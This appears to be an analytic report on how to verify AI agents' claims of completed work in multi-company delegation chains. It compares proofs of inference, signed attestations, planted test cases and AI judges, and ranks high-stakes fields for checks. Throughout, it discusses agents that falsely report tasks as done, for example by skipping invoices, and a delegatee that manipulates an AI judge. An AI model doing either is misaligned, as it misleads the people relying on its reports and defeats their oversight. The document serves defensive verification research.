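| Attestable, 2026 | 31 billion | 0.019 s | one H100 |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 0.023 s | one RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 0.009 s | one H100 |

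These figures are only roughly comparable. Part of the gap between the first row and the others arises because, as Xia and colleagues explain, newer systems prove a whole text at once instead of proving the growing text again for every new token.

At Solberg's prices, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If C used one such request for each of its 80 invoices, generating the proofs would cost about $5 and take two hours on one graphics processor, while running the model would cost about 11 cents. That might be acceptable on a $40 job, but B would receive more than 10 gigabytes of proofs and need about 25 minutes to check them on one processor core. FlashProve's proofs are smaller, at about 19 megabytes each, but they cover only 1,024 tokens at a time, and an agent reading invoices could easily exceed that.

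Re-running the model takes less computation than a proof, but two honest parties may get different answers. Computers round decimal numbers after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different graphics processors add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order. On one type of processor, it added 58% to the running time of a 1-billion-parameter model and 98% to that of an 8-billion-parameter model. When two parties run the larger model, the total computing time is about four times that of one ordinary run, well below that of any current proof. In a dispute, the referee repeats only a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication.

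Proof systems avoid the rounding problem by using a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, but this version can give different answers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the most likely choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. Sable's version agreed with the ordinary model's first choice at 86.3% of positions. The practical loss may be small, since two other models that Solberg converted stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But a supplier would have to either serve customers the whole-number version or accept a looser check.

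Looser checks require less computation but leave some of the supplier's work unchecked. *FlashProve-Next*, an independent project despite its name, lets the supplier run the ordinary model and then proves a random sample of the calculations. Under its default settings, a supplier could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only the values along a path through the network. Its method commits to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of a model that size.

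Privacy is another trade-off. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but Sable does not, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

### Which proof would expose C

This effort would be wasted on the invoice job if C proved the wrong thing. Suppose C's model opens 30 delivery records and falsely reports "completed, no mismatches". A proof that the model ran correctly would still be valid, because the model did produce that report from the text it received. Secure hardware would sign a truthful statement about the same run, and an exact re-run would give the same false report. Song's *FlashProve-Next* explicitly does not cover false replies from outside tools or a model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short.

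B needs a proof about the matching program instead. The proof also has to be tied to a fixed set of inputs, because if C could choose the invoices, it could provide a proof that covered only the 30 it had checked.

| What C proves | Could C produce the proof after opening only 30 records? |
|---|---|
| C's model produced the report from the text it received | Yes |
| The matching program ran on B's 80 invoices and on delivery quantities that C supplied | Yes, by copying the billed quantity for the other 50 |
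| The matching program ran on B's 80 invoices and on 80 delivery records signed by the database's operator | No |

For the last proof, the program would check the operator's signature on each record and confirm that the record belongs to the right invoice. C would need all 80 records to satisfy the equations, so it could not produce the proof without the 50 it never opened. If one of those showed a mismatch, C could not prove a count of zero.

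If the operator doesn't sign its records, C might use a web proof, which shows that data came from a particular web service. Another participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion points out that this is different from proving that a computation ran. The case in the third row of the table needs both kinds of evidence.

Even then, the proof would cover only what the records contain. If a driver marked a parcel as delivered and took it home, the database operator would sign a false record, the matching program would report a match, and the proof would be valid. Someone at the warehouse would have to notice that the parcel was missing. Secure hardware and re-execution have the same limit, because both would process the false record correctly.

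The program also needs an exact definition of a match. A supplier may bill for "2 cases of paper" when the delivery record lists "10 reams". A fixed program can handle this only if somebody has given it the conversion, and such untidy cases are a common reason to use an AI agent. If the decision depends on the model's judgement, C can prove that a particular model made it, but not that it was right. C could divide the work, using its model to find the delivery record for each invoice and interpret the units, and a fixed program to compare the quantities. B would still have to check the model's interpretations, but the proof would cover every comparison.

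For a job this small, a zero-knowledge proof is worthwhile mainly when B is not allowed to see the delivery records. If B can open the signed records that C collected, B can run the matching program itself in less time than C would need to generate a proof.

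## Whether a check at one step can be trusted further up the chain

A and B can both verify a proof that the matching program ran on all 80 signed delivery records, so it gives them equal assurance. Most other checks give less assurance further up the chain. If B opens ten of C's delivery records and finds them in order, A receives only B's statement that it did so. The five approaches to completion differ mainly on who should check C's work, and therefore on what a company two steps away can rely on.

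| Approach | Who checks C's work | What A can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Leave checks to applications | Each delegator in its own way, and A's company at the end | Its own final check |
| Limit authority first | Nobody in particular | A limit on the damage C could do directly |
| Sign records | Nobody, until a dispute | Evidence of who reported what |
| Agree on evidence in advance | The verifier named in each contract | That verifier's verdict, and the evidence if B passes it on |
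| Prove the computation | Anyone who receives the proof | The proof |

### Recursive verification and liability

A has no contract with C and may not have access to C's work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that verification move up the chain one step at a time. B monitors C and writes and signs a short report, such as "Sub-task_2 completed, quality score: 0.87", which it includes in its update to A. A monitors how well B monitors C. At the end, B verifies C's part and sends A the finished work with all the attestations it has collected. A checks B's own 120 invoices directly and, for the other 80, checks that B verified them properly.

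This last step is the weak one, because A performs it by inspecting C's signed attestation, which B supplies. A cannot tell from C's signature or B's how many records B opened. Tomašev and colleagues accept that A must be able to trust B's checking, and suggest that a third party certify B's monitoring process. A certificate would show that B has a sound procedure, but not that B followed it on this job.

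Liability follows the same path. If A's company pays for goods that never arrived, it claims against B's company, which is liable even if a subcontractor was at fault. B's company then claims against C's. This gives B a reason to check even when A can't watch. But C charged only $40, and a single undelivered order could cost thousands. If C's company cannot pay, B's company bears the loss.

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the principal for renewed authority. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling obligations between agents, makes an agent's choice of delegatee part of its record, so B's record would suffer for hiring C on poor terms even if B had matched its own 120 invoices perfectly.

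### One check and two signature inspections

Suppose each check of finished work catches a false claim with probability 0.7. B checks C's work, A checks it again, and A's company checks it a third time. If the three checks are independent, a false claim gets past all of them with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%.

Now suppose only B checks the work. A inspects B's signature, and A's company inspects A's. Both signatures are valid whether or not C told the truth, so the chance of missing a false claim stays at 30%.

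| What the three parties do | False claims caught, of 1,000 | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|
| All three check the work independently | 973 | 27 |
| One checks the work, two inspect signatures | 700 | 300 |
| All three inspect signatures | 0 | 1,000 |

Two more hops with independent checks would cut missed claims to about 2 in 1,000, but two more signature inspections would leave them at 300 in 1,000. The longer list of attestations might still look more reassuring.

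How far A should trust a claim that B has approved also depends on how often C's claims are false to begin with. If 7% are false, as in the customer-service runs, B's check leaves about 2% of the approved claims false. If 53% are false, as in the long file reviews, it leaves about 25%. (Both figures assume that B never rejects a true claim.)

Checking B's work more rigorously does not correct a bad input from C. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) calls verifiability a property of the whole chain, because re-running one agent shows only that it processed its input faithfully. Re-running B's software would confirm that it copied C's 80 rows correctly, even if C had invented 50 of them. Checking more signatures has a similar limit. In the system of Laws and colleagues, an agent can verify either its immediate predecessor's signature alone or the entire signed history. The fuller check detects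 tampering anywhere in the history but does not detect a skipped invoice.

### Random rechecks and planted mismatches

B can do better than accept C's word without repeating the whole job, but the choice of test matters a great deal. Assume that 2% of invoices are true mismatches and that C reports all 50 skipped invoices as matching. For any one of the 80, the chance that C skipped it and got it wrong is 50/80 × 0.02, or 0.0125. If B rechecks ten at random, its chance of finding an error is

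1 − (1 − 0.0125)¹⁰ ≈ 0.12

C's guess of "match" is right for 98% of the invoices it never opened, so most rechecks confirm it. B would have to recheck about 55 invoices to have a 50% chance of finding an error. Even rechecking all 80 would find an error only 64% of the time, because in the other cases the 50 skipped invoices contain no mismatch.

Rechecks are much stronger when C has to return evidence with each verdict, such as the name of the person who signed for the delivery, because C can rarely guess that evidence.

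Planted mismatches, the hidden test cases that B could add in its own software, avoid the problem of lucky guesses. If B plants five among the 80 invoices, C reports all five only if they are all among the 30 it checks. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that B exposes C is

1 − C(30, 5)/C(80, 5) = 1 − 142,506/24,040,016 ≈ 0.994

Both methods weaken as C skips fewer invoices:

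| Invoices C skips | Chance that ten random rechecks find an error | Chance that five planted mismatches expose C |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 6% |

Planting errors also works from further up the chain. Altering five of the original 200 invoices gave A about a 77% chance of catching C's omission, and altering 15 would raise it to about 99%.

However, planting test cases works only if the delegator can change the input and knows the right answer. B can't plant mismatches if C collects the invoices directly from suppliers, or if each invoice carries a supplier's signature that any change would invalidate. A delegator can't hide a test case in a single hotel booking, and a market report has no known answer to compare against. Planting is also unacceptable where a false case could have real effects before anyone removes it, such as a false order that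 causes goods to be shipped.

The delegatee must also be unable to recognise the planted cases. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that artificial errors can be easy to spot. They examined a benchmark whose makers had inserted mistakes into agent runs by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt. A simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation identified the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two agent systems. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. A changed quantity probably leaves fewer traces than a mistake written by an AI model, but B would still need to adjust the invoice's total to match.

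### How well AI models judge other agents' work

Many tasks have no answer that a program can look up, so delegators often use an AI model to judge the result. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested such judges on 931 runs of agents working in phone apps, which people had labelled as successes or failures. Across six methods and five models, the judges agreed with the labels in 76% to 91% of runs. Pairs of human reviewers had initially agreed with each other 88% of the time. The kind of mistake also depended on the model, as one tended to reject finished work and another tended to accept unfinished work. Accepting unfinished work is usually the more expensive mistake for a delegator about to make a payment, and an overall accuracy figure does not show whether a judge tends to make it.

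Where a program can read the result directly, it is often a better check than an AI judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an AI judge matched the human verdict on 95 of 120 desktop tasks, while programs that inspected the application's final state matched it on 113. The judge worked from the agent's trace and screenshots, which make it hard to spot small errors such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. The programs agreed with people about 85% of the time before an automated process repaired some of their faults, and 94% afterwards.

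The evidence a judge receives can matter more than the model it runs on. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the work of a simulated support desk without changing the final reply to the customer. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault. It flagged the matching clean runs equally often because its input was identical, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. B has the same problem as the first judge if it receives only "completed, no mismatches".

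Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how hiding steps behind a delegation affects a judge's verdict. They had seven models judge finished runs from four benchmarks, first with all the steps visible, then with part of each run replaced by a delegation and its returned result. Of the verdicts that had been correct, 30.9% became wrong or unusable, although the work had not changed.

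When steps were missing, judges told to answer directly more often gave a wrong verdict, while those told to identify their evidence first more often declined to decide. A refusal is inconvenient but much safer than a wrong approval when the next step is a payment. Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts across delegation and two other ways of hiding detail, so most of the loss seems to come from missing evidence, which a delegatee could supply.

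### Judges that make the same mistakes

Three AI checks are unlikely to achieve the 2.7% miss rate of three independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A majority vote of the models would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Kohli estimates that the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

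The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If checks with a 30% miss rate had correlated errors of this size, the chance that two would both miss a false claim would rise from 9% to

0.3² + 0.39 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 17%

For three checks, a standard model of correlated errors (the beta-binomial) gives about 12%. This figure is only an illustration, because Kohli's questions were not completion checks. It is more than four times the ideal figure, but well below the 30% that remains when two of the three parties only inspect signatures.

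Checks between models from the same company or family are a particular concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as a judge tends to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

Judges also prefer their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four older families of open-weight models favoured their own family,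 even though no judge assessed its own output. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge from that family than from the others.

These two studies measured preferences between answers, not decisions about whether a task was complete. Still, they give B a good reason to choose a checker from a different model family than C's. To do that, B must know which model C uses, and A2A does not require C to reveal it.

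A dishonest delegatee can also write its output to manipulate an AI judge, so a judge that is accurate on honest work may still misjudge such output.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Liability can pass down the chain only if somebody can establish which agent was at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a test in which an AI model reads the log of a failed run and must name the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred.

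Recent methods help a model trace an error back to its source. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, have the model map which later steps reused each agent's output, then follow the map backwards while checking the log. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also ask whether correcting a suspected step would have prevented the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a separate test from 220 failed runs to measure how much the missing parts of a log matter.

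| Method and evidence | Failed runs | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 with the raw log | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 67% | 46% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 with the map | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 71% | 55% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 with the map | Who&When, hand-built system | 64% | 29% |
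| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 67% | 50% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, hand-built system | 74% | 33% |
| Chen and colleagues, full log | Three agent systems | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, without agents' inputs or system details | Three agent systems | 54% | 17% |

Even the better methods blame the wrong agent in roughly 26% to 36% of cases. That level of accuracy may help an engineer find a bug, but it is far too low for deciding which company should pay. Chen and colleagues' figures are also somewhat too favorable, because their model had the correct answer to the original task. The auditor that Laws and colleagues tested on signed traces did much better, but it was told in advance that exactly one agent was malicious.

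High scores can be misleading too. Xu and Gao trained small models to find errors inserted in one set of agent runs, and the models reached almost 100% accuracy. They did so partly by learning that the agent's written reasoning always stopped at the error. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after that point, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Without such training, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56% to 59% of the errors in the original runs.

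Who is responsible also depends on what "responsible" means. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a verifier is at fault if it should have caught an earlier error and didn't. If B had agreed to check C's work, the rule would blame B for the 50 skipped invoices, as A's contract would. That is a reasonable way to decide who owes compensation, but a company that fixed only B's check would still have an agent that skips invoices.

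### When B wants to keep C secret

B may have good commercial reasons to hide C. If A learned that C matches 80 invoices for $40, it could hire C directly next time. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this conflict, which is one reason they have A rely on B's attestation. Other designs force B to disclose more. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* proposes a record that names the company that released the output, so a verifier who followed the chain would find C's company.

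Sheshanarayana and Goli found that 30.9% of verdicts were lost behind a delegation boundary, which suggests that secrecy weakens checks. But they hid the delegated work, not the delegatee's name. B could remove C's name from the table and still pass on the delivery record number for each invoice, so that A could open some of the records itself. This would probably preserve most of the evidence's value, provided nothing else in the table identified C.

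If C's work is too confidential for A to see, C could supply a zero-knowledge proof where the task allows one. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a trusted service that reports on progress without identifying the people or companies involved. If neither is possible, B could accept full liability for C's work, but A would still need some other way to discover a loss before B could compensate it.

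Secrecy creates another problem when A pays for a second opinion. Suppose A gives the same 200 invoices to B and to another company, and both secretly pass the difficult ones to C. Their reports agree, and A assumes that two companies checked every invoice independently, although C checked the difficult ones for both. To prevent this without naming C to A, both companies could disclose their subcontractors to an auditor, who would tell A only whether the lists overlapped.

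### What evidence would settle the disagreement

There is no figure for how often a false claim survives when the next company sees only a signed check. The studies of AI judges test single judges or panels, not a chain of companies that each rely on the one below.

An experiment could give the same jobs to chains of two, three and four agents, with the last agent leaving out known parts of the work. Depending on the group, the first agent would receive a signed verdict, a verdict with the underlying evidence, or a proof where one is practical. In another group, it would ignore the attestations and use planted cases. For each group, researchers would count the false claims accepted and the true claims rejected, and record the cost. They would also need to vary whether the checkers use the same model family and whether the agents in the middle are penalized for signing without checking.

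If signed verdicts caught nearly as many false claims as the underlying evidence did, even in long chains, the recursive scheme would be good enough for most work and B could keep C secret. If the error rate fell sharply only when the evidence was passed up with the verdict, protocols would need a standard way to carry it. If planted cases worked well, that would favour leaving checks to applications, at least for tasks that allow planting. If most failures came from agents that signed without checking, more attestations would not help, and there would be a stronger case for proofs and for records kept by outsiders.

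Companies already using delegation chains could provide part of the answer sooner. An independent auditor could reopen a random sample of signed checks, redo the work and publish how many were wrong, grouped by the number of hops between the check and the company that relied on it.

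## Which high-consequence fields need completion checks first

Independent audits cost money, and so does passing evidence up a chain, so companies and regulators will have to choose where to require them first. Four criteria can set the order:

- Nobody can undo the harm.
- A false "done" stays hidden until the harm occurs.
- The work crosses organisations, so whoever relies on the claim can't inspect the system where the work took place.
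- Agents already do the work.

Tomašev and colleagues also sort tasks by whether their effects are reversible. Drafting an email is reversible, while making a trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider is not. If a critical, irreversible task fails, they want the system to stop at once or call in a person rather than hand the task to another agent.

A rough formula combines the criteria:

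expected loss = N × f × (1 − d) × L

The expected loss from false completion reports is N × f × (1 − d) × L, where N is the number of tasks that agents handle, f is the share they falsely report as done, d is the chance that somebody notices in time, and L is the unrecoverable loss from one unnoticed failure. d is usually lower when work crosses organisations. In a hypothetical example, agents book 10,000 medical follow-ups, falsely report 1% of them as booked, and staff notice half of the errors in time, so 50 patients miss their appointments. If agents completed 100 aircraft maintenance records with the same error rate and inspectors caught 99% of the false ones, the expected number of unnoticed errors would be 0.01. A field with less dramatic failures can therefore need new checks sooner.

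### Fields that researchers and lawmakers have named

Tomašev and colleagues name health care and critical infrastructure as fields where an agent should receive permissions only when it needs them and only for the immediate task, with approval from a person or third party where appropriate. They also include health data and financial transactions among their examples for mandatory "safety floors", but they do not rank the fields.

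The EU's list of high-risk AI uses is only a partial guide to which fields need completion checks first, because lawmakers chose the uses for their possible effects on people, not for how hard it is to check a completion claim. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the list includes critical infrastructure, creditworthiness, the pricing of life and health insurance, and medical devices.

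### Health care

Epic, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, has a tool that reads chest X-ray reports. If a report calls for follow-up on an unexpected finding, the tool can add the finding to the patient's record and schedule the appointment, Epic's chief medical officer said in March 2026 (TechTarget, *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*).

In a hypothetical failure, an agent requests a follow-up scan from a separate imaging centre and reports "follow-up scheduled". The centre receives the request but has no free slot, so it never books an appointment. The doctor sees the follow-up marked as closed, and the patient hears nothing. By the time the patient has symptoms, a tumour that surgeons could have removed when it was small has spread.

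An agent can report a medication change or referral as complete when it has finished only its own part, even though the patient's safety depends on what the pharmacy or clinic does next. For example, an agent might lower the dose of a blood thinner in the hospital's record while the pharmacy keeps dispensing the old dose, which could cause dangerous bleeding. Or it might count a referral as complete once it has sent the letter, although the specialist's clinic never accepted the patient.

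Agents already do some of this work. PolyAI (2026), which sells agents that talk to patients, announced that PDS Health had begun using them to reschedule appointments in June 2026. PDS Health supports more than 1,100 dental and medical offices. Pennic (2026) reported in *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* that Heidi, known for software that writes clinical notes, has begun carrying out tasks after a visit. Landi (2026) reported on 21 October in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic's agents could now perform tasks in other companies' applications.

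More of these chains will soon cross organisations. Epic intends to let outside agents connect to its software through MCP in 2027 (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer expects patients' own agents to start booking appointments, and thinks health systems must either block them or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). A booking could then pass from a patient's agent to a hospital's agent and on to an imaging centre's.

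Checks on human work in hospitals depend heavily on the task. A second nurse often checks a high-risk drug before a patient receives it, but a routine booking usually has no second check.

The best check for these tasks is probably confirmation from the receiving side. The hospital's software would keep the follow-up open until the imaging centre's system had confirmed an appointment and a scan report had arrived. If no report came by the due date, the software would alert a staff member. The alert would also catch cases where a patient forgot to attend. To confirm a medication change, the software could read the dose from the pharmacy's system.

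Alerts should be reserved for these exceptions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many verification requests may start approving them without looking closely. They also describe the "moral crumple zone", in which a human expert has no real control over a decision and is there mainly to take the blame. A doctor who clicks "confirm" on 200 bookings a day would be in that position.

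Whether outside software can perform the check depends on what Epic makes available. Epic's representative did not specify which functions the incoming MCP connections would offer. Brendan Keeler, a consultant on health data exchange, argued at the same event that MCP inherits the limits of the system behind it. An outside agent that is allowed to request an appointment but can't read the imaging centre's confirmation would still have to rely on a claim that the appointment was booked.

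### Software updates and security patches

Security patching provides a real case of work falsely reported as complete, though by people rather than AI agents. On 25 September 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) ordered federal agencies to find certain Cisco security devices on their networks and deal with two vulnerabilities that attackers were using. The agencies had to list the devices and report their actions by 2 October, according to SecurityWeek.

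When CISA analysed the reports, it found devices that agencies had marked "patched" although the installed version was still vulnerable. Help Net Security's *“Patched” but still exposed* reported in November that attackers were exploiting such versions inside federal agencies. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* describes multiple organisations that believed they had applied the updates. Staff had apparently made honest mistakes, installing an update that did not fix the problem.

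The agencies must have reported more than the word "patched", since CISA had enough detail to spot the mistake. CISA then published the minimum safe version for each product line. With that list, an agency can replace a vague claim with a condition that software can test, such as "all 40 devices run at least this version".

In April 2026, Cisco disclosed that attackers could remain on a device even after its owner installed a fixed software version from September 2025, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. An agency could therefore have truthfully reported "patched" while an attacker still had access. CISA's original order went beyond version numbers by also requiring agencies to send memory files from devices for forensic analysis by the end of 26 September, which gave CISA evidence it could examine itself.

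The problem also affects operators of physical systems. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive 25-03* relayed to water utilities the warning that an organisation's fix may be incomplete if it didn't address both vulnerabilities.

AI agents could repeat this error on a larger scale. Coding agents are already widely used, and the one that reported production "deployed and healthy" had also relied on the wrong version. A delegator should specify the required version and the list of devices in advance, then have a separate scanner read the version from each device. If attackers may already have access, a specialist also needs forensic evidence, because a compromised device could misreport its state.

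### Payments and procurement

If A's company trusts C's report of "completed, no mismatches", it may pay for 50 deliveries that nobody checked. A supplier that billed for 100 boxes and delivered 60 keeps the payment for the missing 40, and the company may not notice until it counts its stock.

Accounts departments have long guarded against this by comparing the order, the delivery record and the invoice before payment. Many also have one employee place the order and another approve payment. An agent can weaken that separation without breaking any formal rule. If the employee who approves payment relies on C's report, and C relies on the supplier's invoice, no independent comparison remains.

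By August 2026, companies were using A2A in supply chains and financial services. Payment mandates can prove what a buyer authorised, but the buyer still needs evidence of delivery before releasing the money.

Losses here are often easier to recover than in health care. A buyer can dispute a card payment or deduct an overpayment from the next bill, although a transfer to a fraudster may never be recovered. Because some payments can't be reversed, A's company could hold each payment until the invoice has a matching record from the warehouse or carrier. It could also plant a few false invoices to test whether its agents find them. For small bills from regular suppliers, checking a random sample would probably be enough.

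### Power and industrial control

A factory's maintenance agent asks a control agent to isolate a pump so that a mechanic can repair it. The control agent sends the command to open the electrical switch, receives an acknowledgement, and reports "pump isolated". But the switch has jammed, so the pump still has power and starts while the mechanic's hand is inside. At a substation, the same mistake could leave a repair crew next to a live power line.

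The acknowledgement was genuine, but it showed only that the switch had received the command. Some agents in the file-copying experiment made the same mistake when they treated accepted transfer jobs as completed.

Under existing safety rules, people already can't rely on that kind of evidence. The US workplace rule on locking out machinery, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires an authorised employee to verify that a machine is isolated and de-energised before starting work. For an agent, the equivalent would be a reading from an instrument that the control agent can't write to, followed by the mechanic's own test at the pump. A computational proof would not help, because it could only cover the data the agent received.

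Tomašev and colleagues' advice on permissions is especially relevant here, because a check made after an explosion is too late to prevent harm. The control agent should have permission to operate only one switch for one job, and should need a person's approval where a mistake could injure somebody. It is unclear how far agents already operate such equipment, which is the main reason this field is not ranked first.

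### Drug manufacture and aircraft maintenance

US aviation law has one of the clearest rules on independent checking. Under eCFR's *§ 121.371 Required inspection personnel*, nobody may do a required inspection of an item they worked on. The inspector must have the right certificate, training and authorisation, and must work under the supervision and control of an inspection unit. Airlines may contract out maintenance, including on items subject to required inspection, only if they meet the conditions in eCFR's *§ 121.368 Contract maintenance*.

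In aircraft maintenance, the danger from agents may come from errors in paperwork. An agent that assembles an airliner's overnight maintenance records could mistake the mechanic's signature for the inspector's on a flight-control repair and report "all inspections complete". If the mechanic had connected a cable wrongly, the aircraft would then leave with the fault, and no second person would have examined the repair. To prevent this, the airline's release software could require a record that comes directly from the inspection unit and names someone other than the mechanic.

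If agents ever carried out such inspections, the ban on inspecting one's own work would also have to cover work done by another copy of the same model. The precedent of a separate inspection unit suggests that the checker should also answer to a different manager or company from the agent that did the work.

US rules for drug manufacture also require a second person at several steps (govinfo, 2021). A second person must examine each container of weighed ingredient and confirm that the weight and label are correct and that quality control has released the ingredient. One person must add each ingredient to the batch and another must verify it. If automated equipment does the weighing or adding, only one person needs to check it.

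The provision on automated equipment (eCFR) requires the one remaining person to check that the equipment performed the operation properly. It also requires backup data to be exact, complete and safe from alteration or loss. A separate regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, calls for secure, time-stamped audit trails of entries and changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered decades ago what to do when the "person" who performs or checks a step is a computer. FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1982) explains that the purpose of the record is to assure that each significant step was in fact performed properly. A manufacturer may rely on a computer if it does three things:

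1. It documents the program's checks and its performance.
2. It validates the program that controls the steps.
3. It records specific checks at the first step, at any step where the process branches, and at the last step.

The manufacturer must also show that the computer examines the same conditions a human would, at least as accurately. This would be a sensible standard for AI verifiers in other fields too, because it requires measured accuracy on the specific task rather than a general claim that the verifier is capable.

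In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The company had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records, and had not reviewed them properly. It had also shipped products without validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors asked about this, the company replied that the agent had never mentioned the requirement. The agent had left out a requirement rather than falsely reporting that it was met, but the company had still treated the agent's output as complete. The letter was the FDA's fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

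The company also made a mistake unrelated to AI when it accepted its suppliers' certificates of analysis without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable, which the FDA requires at appropriate intervals. A supplier's certificate is much like B's signed statement that it checked C's work, so drug regulators already have a partial answer to the problem of trusting a check further up a chain. They expect manufacturers to retest often enough to know whether the certificates are reliable. The FDA also regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, which remains responsible for its drugs regardless of its contracts.

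This weakness could lead a purchasing agent to falsely mark an ingredient "tested" because a certificate was on file. A contaminated ingredient might then enter thousands of bottles, and the FDA notes that contaminated ingredients have caused fatal poisonings. The laboratory's own result, tied to the lot number, would be much better evidence. If the manufacturer resumes production and uses agents again, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear the agents' output.

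### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

Most of the rules above each apply to a single industry, while the EU AI Act's logging duty applies to high-risk AI systems in many. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs to span the system's whole lifetime and record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and these include the identity of the people who verified the results.

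Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers have the same six-month minimum, according to BAUER GROUP's draft compliance notes, *Record-Keeping*. Six months could be too short for the missed scan if the follow-up was due after a year.

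European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed these duties:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Critical infrastructure, creditworthiness, life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components | Medical devices, lifts, toys | 2 August 2028 |

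A system on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Before lawmakers adopted the delay, critics said it would encourage companies to release risky systems early (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Agents may lose the exemption more easily than other products because their developers change them often, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant design change.

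The amended law also narrows what counts as a safety component. A system whose only purpose is to assist users, improve performance or automate a service does not qualify. An agent that books follow-up scans would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a false report from it could lead to a patient's death. Even if the rules applied, a log entry of "follow-up scheduled" could satisfy them without anyone having confirmed the appointment.

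### The case for starting with lightly regulated work

There is a good argument against putting the most dangerous fields first. Airlines and drug makers already have inspectors, second signatures and regulators who can stop production, so their d in the formula above is already high. A small firm that uses agents to check insurance claims or tenants' repair requests may have none of these protections and could gain more from a simple new check.

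Hospitals are also cautious about using agents for clinical work, where the danger is most obvious. In *Health systems scale AI agents*, published by Becker's Hospital Review in February 2026, executives said most of their agents did administrative work. Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents because it wanted governance, security and monitoring in place first. An executive at Northwestern Medicine described high-stakes clinical use as still in "the first inning".

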